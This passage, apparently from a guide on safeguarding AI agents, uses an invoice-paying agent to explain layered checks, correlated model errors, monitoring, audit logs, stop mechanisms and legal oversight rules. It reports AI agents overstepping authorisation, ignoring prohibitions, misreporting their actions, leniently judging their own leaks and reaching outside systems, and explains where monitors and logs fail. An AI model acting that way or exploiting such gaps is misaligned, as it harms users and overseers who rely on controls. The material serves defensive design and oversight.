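10 + 90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1.

The company would pay about ten faulty invoices a month instead of fewer than one. Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference, because every check has the same 20% miss rate in both cases. In general, if each of n checks misses a share m of the faults, and a share b lies in a blind spot common to all of them, the share that gets past every check is b + (1 − b) × ((m − b)/(1 − b))ⁿ. Adding checks shrinks only the second term.

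A fourth check of the same kind would therefore reduce the 10.1 faulty payments to about 10.0. A much worse check that missed half of all faults, independently of the other three, would halve the total to about 5.

Every check also stops some good invoices. If each of the three checks independently stops 2% of the 9,900 good invoices, 94.1% (0.98³) get past all three. People have to spend time sorting out the other 5.9%, about 580 invoices. The checks also stop about 90 faulty invoices, so only about one in seven of the stopped invoices has anything wrong with it. A fourth such check would stop nearly 190 more good ones. Overlap between checks helps with good invoices, because if all three stopped the same ones, the total would be only about 200.

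### Letting any check block, or asking for a second opinion

These sums hold only if any one check can stop a payment. Kachuee and colleagues built a system that works this way, applying the strictest verdict when its checks return different ones. From strictest to most lenient, the verdicts are to block the action, ask the user, send the agent feedback, or allow the action.

A company can instead use a second check only to review what the first one stopped. It then blocks a payment only if both checks flag it, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. With two independent checks like those above, the false alarm rate would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which is about 4 good invoices a month. The miss rate would rise to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

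Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that combines both arrangements. AI models decide on actions that a user would otherwise have to approve. A probe scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds a likely prompt injection. Harmless tools, such as file search, need no further check, nor do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Most other actions go to a fast model instructed to err on the side of blocking. The model checks an action again, this time reasoning step by step, only if the first check flags it.

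| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" actions go beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared files during a clean-up. The 52 cases are a small sample, but misses rose in the synthetic cases as well. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic presents auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all permission requests, but advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

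Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 33% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). Anthropic limits the disruption by returning each refusal to the agent with a reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way to proceed. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user for input.

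### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The hope that separate checks will fail independently is older than language models. In the late 1970s, software engineers proposed having several teams write the same program, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that these versions would fail independently.

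Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and instructed them not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and needed to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

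Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while only about 127 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong results because computers have limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Programs from both universities had faults in common, so students from different departments still made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder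 than others and lead different people to make the same errors.

The experiment covered one small problem. Multiple versions may still improve reliability, but by less than the independence formula predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

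Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions of a program. People are experimenting with the idea again now that AI has made programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

### Mistakes that AI models share

AI models from different companies often learn from similar text by similar methods, so they may share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models for this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one collection of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A company that upgrades all its checkers may therefore make them more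 accurate but less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement, with models that erred choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. This is a reason to hold a payment when any checker objects instead of taking a vote, although doing so means more false alarms.

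Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often a whole panel fails together. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

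Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. As the panel grows, the value approaches 1/r, so adding similar judges would never raise it above about 2.6. Kohli attributes only about 7% of the panel's shortfall to shared difficulty, meaning sentence pairs that people also found hard.

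An average correlation can still understate how often all the checks fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3.0% and 8.1%. The paper also proves that two groups of models can have the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlations, yet differ in how often every member fails at once. Where any check can block a payment, the share of faults that gets through is the rate at which all the checks fail together, so a company has to measure that rate directly.

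People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. None of these tests involved payments or other agent actions, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

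### Leniency towards a model's own work

A company might have the agent's own model check its actions, perhaps by asking "Is this safe?" at the end of the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on tasks such as writing code and handling email. They compared how a model rated an action in a fresh conversation with how it rated the same action when it appeared as the model's own earlier output.

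The models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct. In one setting, they became five times as likely to approve a code change that followed injected instructions. In another, a model scored working code above failing code 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89% of the time when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 out of 10 after it had leaked the document.

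Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The leniency came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and was usually strongest when the model had produced the action itself. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, but judging in a fresh conversation largely avoided the problem. Developers can miss the bias if they test a checker on other models' work, because the bias is often weak or absent there. The invoice company should therefore start a new conversation for each check and test the checker on payments drafted by its own agent.

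A model can also overrate other models from the same company. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. Whenever both models had made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as right.

### Making the checks different

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware engineers prevent joint failures by looking for common causes and changing the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance. A company can do the same for the checks on an agent by varying their evidence, methods, access and underlying models.

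A check that uses different evidence would help most with the chair invoice. Three models that read the clerk's delivery record would probably all approve the payment, but a call to the office that received the chairs could reveal that ten were missing.

In Anthropic's auto mode, the model that checks actions receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for approval, and instructions hidden in a document don't reach the checker. When Anthropic included the missing material, the checker did worse on overeager actions. Without it, though, the checker cannot distinguish a file or job name the agent looked up from one it made up. Giving the checker only the commands reduced misses further, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

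Checkers can also benefit from facts that don't depend on the agent's account. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public or private. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the improved checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

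As with separation of duties, the agent should not be able to change the records, limits or instructions used to check its actions.

Different methods fail for different reasons. Yin combined a gate, which controls whether a risky action may happen, with a check on the action's details, such as the recipient. A payment that someone has confirmed can still fail the second check if the recipient isn't on the approved list. A second model could catch a suspicious purchase that satisfies every rule, and a spending limit would still apply even if a clever message fooled that model.

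Switching to another company's model is easy, but it may bring the least independence. Kachuee and colleagues use Google's Gemma as the checker whichever model runs the agent, which should at least reduce a model's leniency toward its own output. But when Chen compared 15 models on a mixed set of questions, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

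### Protection and lost work in tests on agents

Kachuee and colleagues at Oracle tested their layers on six benchmarks with three agent models. AI checkers looked for injected instructions in user messages and tool results, and judged whether the user's request justified each action that would change something. Other checks covered messages between agents. Together, the layers reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the agent model. If 30 in 100 attacks had worked before, between 4 and 9 would still work.

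The guarded agents also met the study's criterion for useful work, which allowed some loss of performance. Their success rate on harmless tasks had to stay at or above the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded agent. An AI agent wrote the configurations using documentation and sample cases from each public benchmark, so a company would have to prepare and test its own.

Yin's results show more clearly how much these checks can reduce the useful work an agent completes. AgentDojo is a widely used test in which agents carry out everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. On its banking tasks, Yin's gate and detail check reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.3% to 0.5%, but the share of useful work completed also fell from 86.6% to 79.7%.

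Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If the invoice company had the same rates and one invoice in 100 carried an attack, the two layers would stop about 4 attacks a month and leave about 680 more ordinary invoices unfinished. The company might still accept this, because a person can finish an invoice but may never recover a stolen payment. It would also have good reason to use the layers only for large payments or new suppliers.

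Yin's 50 invented scenarios show why safeguards shouldn't be judged only by how many attacks they stop. The gate and detail check together stopped every attack and let all 20 harmless tasks through. A warning in the model's instructions combined with a keyword filter also stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. This was a small study by a single author. The gate alone also stopped every attack, so these scenarios can't show how much the detail check adds.

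Even a single layer of validation can sharply reduce how many harmless tasks an agent completes. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, cut the share of harmless tasks that one strong model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Restricting an agent's access can interfere much less. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed AgentDojo runs with an older model, GPT-4o, in which an AI model chose the permitted tools for each task in advance. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, about as many as without the restriction. These results suggest limiting the agent's tools before adding more checks on how it uses them.

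Evidence from everyday use is thinner. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (89%) in a later test. At the payroll company Gusto, a customer, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, but Anthropic does not say how many were mistaken. Anthropic has since added rules that forbid the checker from ever approving certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

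### Finding out what each layer contributes

How much a layer contributes depends on which other layers are in place. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) examined a system that answers questions from building regulations. A layer that removed tampered passages during the document search contributed only about a third as much when a later layer also rejected such passages. Testing either layer alone would have been misleading about their combined effect.

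Testing a layer by switching it off can also mislead. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (*Deletion Is Not Substitution*, 2026) studied a four-stage gateway developed in their own research group, using 25,000 prompts. Its last stage was an AI model that judged borderline cases. Removing this stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how "switching off" was defined, because the removal also affected what happened to the prompts the model would have judged.

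They then left the stage running but replaced its verdicts with a constant answer, which showed that its verdicts could change at most 152 decisions. All 152 prompts were attacks, so the stage could change those decisions only by letting some attacks through. Replacing the model with a much stronger one hardly changed the results, because the rest of the gateway limited the effect of its verdicts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences. Researchers had measured the contributions of parts in 16 of them by removing or isolating those parts, but had not tested any of the 19 with a constant answer.

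The invoice company could run the same test by making its second model approve everything in a trial with no real money. If the final decisions stay the same, the model is adding cost and delay without adding protection. The company could also plant 100 invoices with known faults and count how many get past every check. If three checks each miss 20% of the faults independently, about one invoice should get through, compared with about ten if the checks share the blind spot in the earlier example. The trial would have to include faults in the company's own records, such as a false delivery entry, because these are the most likely to get past every check.

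## Monitoring: records, alarms and the power to stop

Some harmful actions, like the ten or so faulty invoices a month in the shared blind spot, will get past every check. Monitoring gives a company a chance to find them. It works as a chain: software records what the agent did, a person or program interprets the record, an alarm goes off, someone responds, and someone repairs the damage.

In one live case at OpenAI, stopping an agent took much longer than detecting what it was doing. The agent had used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. Rein (2026) cites OpenAI's timings in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. An agent that paid 10,000 invoices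 a month, evenly around the clock, would make about 39 payments over the full 2.8 hours. One rushing to clear a backlog would make many more.

### What an audit log should contain

An audit log is a protected record of what an agent did, when, under whose authority and with what result. For the bill for 40 chairs, it might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent 3, with its own identity and the version of its model |
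| Authorising person | The accounts manager who assigned the batch |
| Inputs | The supplier's email, the bill, the order and the delivery record |
| Tool calls | Looked up the supplier; drafted a payment of $6,000 |
| Policy verdict | Allowed, with the rule that applied and its version |
| Result | The bank accepted the payment, with the bank's reference number |
| Time | When each step happened |

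Compliance guidance that Jing reviewed recommends recording most of these fields, along with how sensitive the data was. It also recommends writing each entry as the event occurs instead of reconstructing it at the end. This matters because an agent may run out of steps before it reports anything, as often happened in the database trials by Kaya and colleagues.

The log should include refusals as well as completed actions. Ten refused attempts to pay the same new bank account are a warning, even though no money moved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend prioritizing reviews of cases where a safeguard was triggered or a person refused approval. They also recommend logging changes to an agent's identity or privileges, the sources it consulted and its exchanges with other agents.

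Without a joint record of those exchanges, nobody may be able to trace a mistake. In one of the agencies' scenarios, several agents jointly approve payments and an error occurs. Investigators struggle to tell which agent or design choice caused it, because each agent handled only a small part of the task and the logs are fragmented. Using the same case number in every log entry about an invoice would at least let them put the steps in order.

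The agencies warn that recording long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context makes logs huge and repetitive, which hides the useful parts. One solution is to keep a short entry for every action and store the bulky documents separately.

### Protecting the record

An agent can invent entries if it can write to its own log, and remove evidence if it can delete from it. The software-update agent removed evidence when an insider asked it to clean up the firewall logs. The harness, the policy gate and the payment service should therefore write the entries, and the agent should be unable to change them.

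Rein observes that agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour. In recent incidents, they left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs, which made the incidents much easier to notice. But Rein advises companies to treat everything an agent writes as untrusted input, and to treat the systems that record and display it as critical to security. For example, an AI monitor reading a transcript could mistake a sentence in it for an instruction to approve the run.

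Hash chaining is a common way to reveal tampering. Each new log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so if someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. Someone who controls the whole file could recalculate the later fingerprints, so the company should regularly send the latest one to a separate system. Even then, hash chaining can't reveal an event that never reached the log, or show that an attacker was using an agent's stolen key.

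Jing found that records can also disappear without any attacker. The log was complete when programs wrote to it one at a time, but 9.66% of the records were lost when two wrote at once. The loss rose to 21.93% with four writers and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were garbled. Adding a file lock, which makes programs take turns, prevented the loss in five repeated tests at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. For payments, a complete log is usually worth the slower writes.

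The software that read Jing's log also skipped damaged lines without warning. Someone has to count those lines separately, or nobody will know the record is incomplete. Numbering the entries would help reveal missing ones.

A growing log can slow the agent, because the gate and the executor look up earlier approvals in it. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would accumulate about 50,000 entries within a month or two. At that size, finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the log backwards cut the time to less than a millisecond for a recent entry but only to 228 milliseconds for the oldest, so an attacker could still slow the system by repeatedly requesting very old records.

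### Reconstructing an action and understanding it

A good log lets an investigator reconstruct a payment step by step. It might show that the agent read an email, changed the account number on its draft and submitted the draft to the gate. The investigator may still not know why the agent acted on the email, so she may not be able to tell whether it will do the same thing again.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can be a useful lead, but it may not match what drove the choice. In the tests by Khullar and colleagues, a model sometimes rated a leak as far less risky once it had leaked the document itself. If the model had explained the lower rating by calling the document harmless, it would have left out what changed its answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that some AI systems have given false information about their actions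 or intentions.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good to a grader, it may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) discusses how Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure.

The investigator can understand an action more reliably by repeating it with one thing changed. She could give the agent the same invoice without the suspicious email, or with the email but from a different sender, and see whether the agent still changes the account. She would need to run each test many times, because an agent can act differently on identical prompts. These tests are only possible if the log preserved the original inputs and the model version.

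Monitors can also compare what an agent wrote with what it did. The agencies recommend flagging mismatches, such as when an agent said it would check a delivery record but the log contains no such lookup. This can reveal problems without anyone having to decide what the agent was thinking.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious harm is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a month, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

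- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 106 is real. If each takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 168 hours of work a month to find nine or ten harmful runs. Catching every harmful run would add only half a true alarm a month. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 10,500 if half of all alarms were to be real.

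**Staged checks** pass flagged runs to a slower, more careful check before people review them. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. People would then review about 59 runs, of which about 8.6 would be harmful. The real result could be worse if the same things confuse both checks, as often happens with AI models.

**Risk tiers** help reviewers focus on the runs that could do the most damage. Suppose 5,000 of the runs can move money or delete data, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. Reviewers who check only this group's alarms would see about 50 false alarms and 7.6 true ones.

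| Arrangement | Alarms to review | Harmful runs found, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, all runs | about 1,009 | 9.5 |
| Two stages, all runs | about 59 | 8.6 |
| One monitor, high-risk runs only | about 58 | 7.6 |

Both arrangements cut the work by about 94% but miss more harm. The tiers also depend on someone correctly judging which runs are dangerous.

**Sampling** means reviewing some runs at random, whether or not the monitor flagged them. It is a poor way to catch rare events. A random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including any of the 10 harmful ones. If the sample contains no harmful runs, there could still be as many as 300 among the 100,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Sampling works much better for common faults, such as an agent that misreads one invoice in 50.

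Anthropic has used staged checks on a large scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January.

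Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is good evidence that staged checks can make a very large search practical, but weaker evidence about what they miss, since Anthropic already knew about all four incidents. The second stage could find harm only in transcripts that the first had flagged, so both would have missed a harmful run with no sign of internet access. The January incident also shows that a monitor can fail because nobody set it to check the right records.

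### Responding by degrees

If every alarm shut down an agent, the company in the example would have about 1,000 needless shutdowns a month. If nothing happened until a person had investigated, a harmful run could continue for hours. A graduated response avoids both problems by starting with steps that cost little if the alarm turns out to be false. For the invoice agent, the steps could be:

1. Slow it down, for example to five payments an hour.
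2. Restrict it, by withdrawing its permission to request payments to new bank accounts.
3. Pause it before its next action, keeping its work so that it can resume.
4. Isolate it, by cutting its network connections and credentials but preserving its memory for investigators.
5. Shut it down, by ending the program and cancelling its keys.

The company doesn't have to go through these in order. Two payments with the same invoice number might justify slowing the agent, while an attempt to edit the log would justify isolating it at once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which avoids the delay of finding a person to do it.

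Tallam argues that software needs more choices than allowing or refusing an action, and describes six: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the request, deferring it until some condition is met, and rolling back a completed action. For the chair invoice, deferring would mean holding the payment until the office confirmed that all 40 chairs had arrived. Tallam's design lets a monitor intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written, rather than only at the final action.

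Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. If the company pauses the agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment in the ledger, the agent may pay again when it resumes. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the payment service refuse any number it has already processed.

### A stop outside the agent

An instruction to stop is only another message in the agent's context. The agent may not read it until the current command has finished, may misunderstand it, or may be following an attacker's instructions. Agents have also ignored explicit prohibitions, as happened at Replit. A reliable stop therefore has to cut off what the agent needs to work, without relying on its cooperation.

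For the invoice company, the most important of these is the payment service, which can refuse all further requests. The company can also end the agent's program, cancel its credentials and block its network connections. It should do more than one of these, because ending the program won't cancel payments already in the queue, and cancelling one agent's credentials won't affect a sub-agent that has its own. The company has to stop everything the agent started. When about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were sharing a message board, stopping one would have left the rest running.

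The company must also decide what happens if the monitor fails. The monitor can send a regular signal that it is still running, and the payment service can hold all payments when the signal stops. For a task such as sorting incoming mail, letting the agent continue and reviewing its work later may be better.

A stop button that nobody has tested may not work. The six agencies recommend testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. In such a drill, the invoice company could measure how many test payments still go out after someone presses the button.

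### Undoing what the agent did

Stopping an agent prevents the next payment but does not bring back the last one.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It works for things the company controls and has copied, such as a ledger or a database. The company can also roll back the agent to a version that behaved well, and the agencies recommend preparing for this. But restoring the ledger to Monday's version would not return money that left the bank on Tuesday, and it would make the accounts wrong by erasing the record of the payment.

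Compensation leaves the original action in place and adds another to offset it. The company might ask the supplier for a refund, make a correcting entry in the ledger or ask the bank to recall the transfer. An honest supplier who was paid twice will probably return the money, but a fraudster won't and may have emptied the account by the time anyone asks.

Delayed settlement holds an action for a while before it becomes final, so that it can still be reversed. The hold has to last longer than the company takes to notice and respond. In OpenAI's case, this took nearly three hours, so a one-hour hold would have been too short and a one-day hold long enough. No practical hold would have covered the incident that Anthropic found seven months after it happened. Because suppliers dislike waiting, the company could limit the hold to large payments and the first payment to any new or changed bank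 account.

Protection against irreversible harm, such as a leaked password, has to rely mainly on prevention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes.

### Who checks the monitor

If a monitor never raises an alarm, it may be working perfectly or it may be failing to detect anything. Companies therefore usually test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of harmful things an agent might do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines how AI companies use these tests to check the monitors of agents that do their internal work. In offline monitoring, AI monitors read transcripts after the agents have acted, and people review what the monitors flag.

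GovAI, a research organisation, concludes that outsiders cannot tell how well this monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard flagged attacks, and it does not report how many reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

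It asks companies to report what share of their agents' output they monitor, what share of synthetic attacks reaches human reviewers, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. The synthetic attacks must resemble real ones. The first three figures belong together because a high success rate at one stage can hide losses at the others. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' output, its monitor flags 95% of the attacks there, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 75% of what they see. Reviewers would then escalate about 51% of all attacks (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75).

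In practice, some agents run without monitoring. thezvi notes a case in Anthropic's August report of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The monitor could not have caught anything those agents did, however good it was.

Outside reviewers can see some of what the public cannot. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's section on misalignment for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means models pursuing goals that their developers would not approve of. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that Anthropic later announced for outside evaluators.

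Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from what Anthropic had written, so the review cannot show how many attacks the company's monitoring would miss. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and its comments led to only minor changes. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment studied the agents' capabilities, alignment and monitoring, and concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This conclusion does not mean that any agents did so. A company that monitored only the agents it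 knew about could miss such a group.

How much an outsider can publish also varies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

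Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to hold it to account, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. Its involvement has still had some effect, since Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth incident while gathering records to share with METR.

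## Human oversight: what people can approve and supervise

When a policy gate returns no decision on a changed bank account, or a monitor raises an alarm, a person has to decide what to do. Escalation means handing a decision from an agent or an automatic check to a person. Human oversight includes escalation as well as routine approvals and supervision.

### Before, during and after an action

Approval comes before an action takes effect. For example, a manager reads a draft payment of $6,000 for 40 chairs and releases or refuses it. Supervision happens while the agent works, as when a clerk watches it open emails and draft payments, ready to pause it or take over. Review comes afterwards, when an accountant goes through last week's payments and tries to recover any that should not have gone out.

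Each form needs information, time, competence, authority and a real alternative to saying yes:

| | Approval before | Supervision during | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The exact action, with evidence from a source other than the agent | A readable view of the agent's plan and current step | A complete log and the actual result |
| Time | Enough to check before the deadline | Enough to step in before the next action | Enough to act before the damage becomes permanent |
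| Competence | Judging this action | Noticing that a run is going wrong | Tracing the cause and knowing what can be repaired |
| Authority | Refusing or changing the action | Pausing the agent or taking over | Reversing the action or restricting the agent |
| Alternative to yes | Another way to get the work done | A safe point at which to stop | Time and money for corrections |

It is easy to overlook what happens if an approver refuses. A manager with the authority to refuse a payment will probably still approve it if nobody is available to process it by hand and deliveries will stop on Friday unless the supplier is paid.

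Agents are hard to supervise partly because they work fast. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users also have to pursue their own goal while following the agent's plans, tool calls and exchanges between components.

People also control an agent before it proposes anything. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing the result. Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone paying attention later if software enforces them.

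### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that pays suppliers would normally fall outside these categories.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

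- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of the needs in the table but hardly address the need for time. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must be able to do without considering whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

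Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of the technology, so the exception could be wide.

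None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in products, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope.

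### Singapore's four triggers for approval

Article 14 doesn't specify which of an agent's actions a person should approve. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers more guidance, although its framework is voluntary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests four triggers:

- **High stakes**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create legal liability.
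- **Irreversibility**, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- **Outlier behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's job, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits set by the user**, such as a rule that purchases above a certain amount need approval.

If the invoice company applied these triggers literally, a person would have to approve all 10,000 payments a month, because IMDA counts payments as irreversible. The company could narrow the second trigger to payments it is unlikely to get back, such as those to new suppliers or changed bank accounts. A bill for 400 chairs from a supplier that usually sends 40 would count as an outlier. The $6,000 bill might need approval only because a manager has asked to see everything above $5,000.

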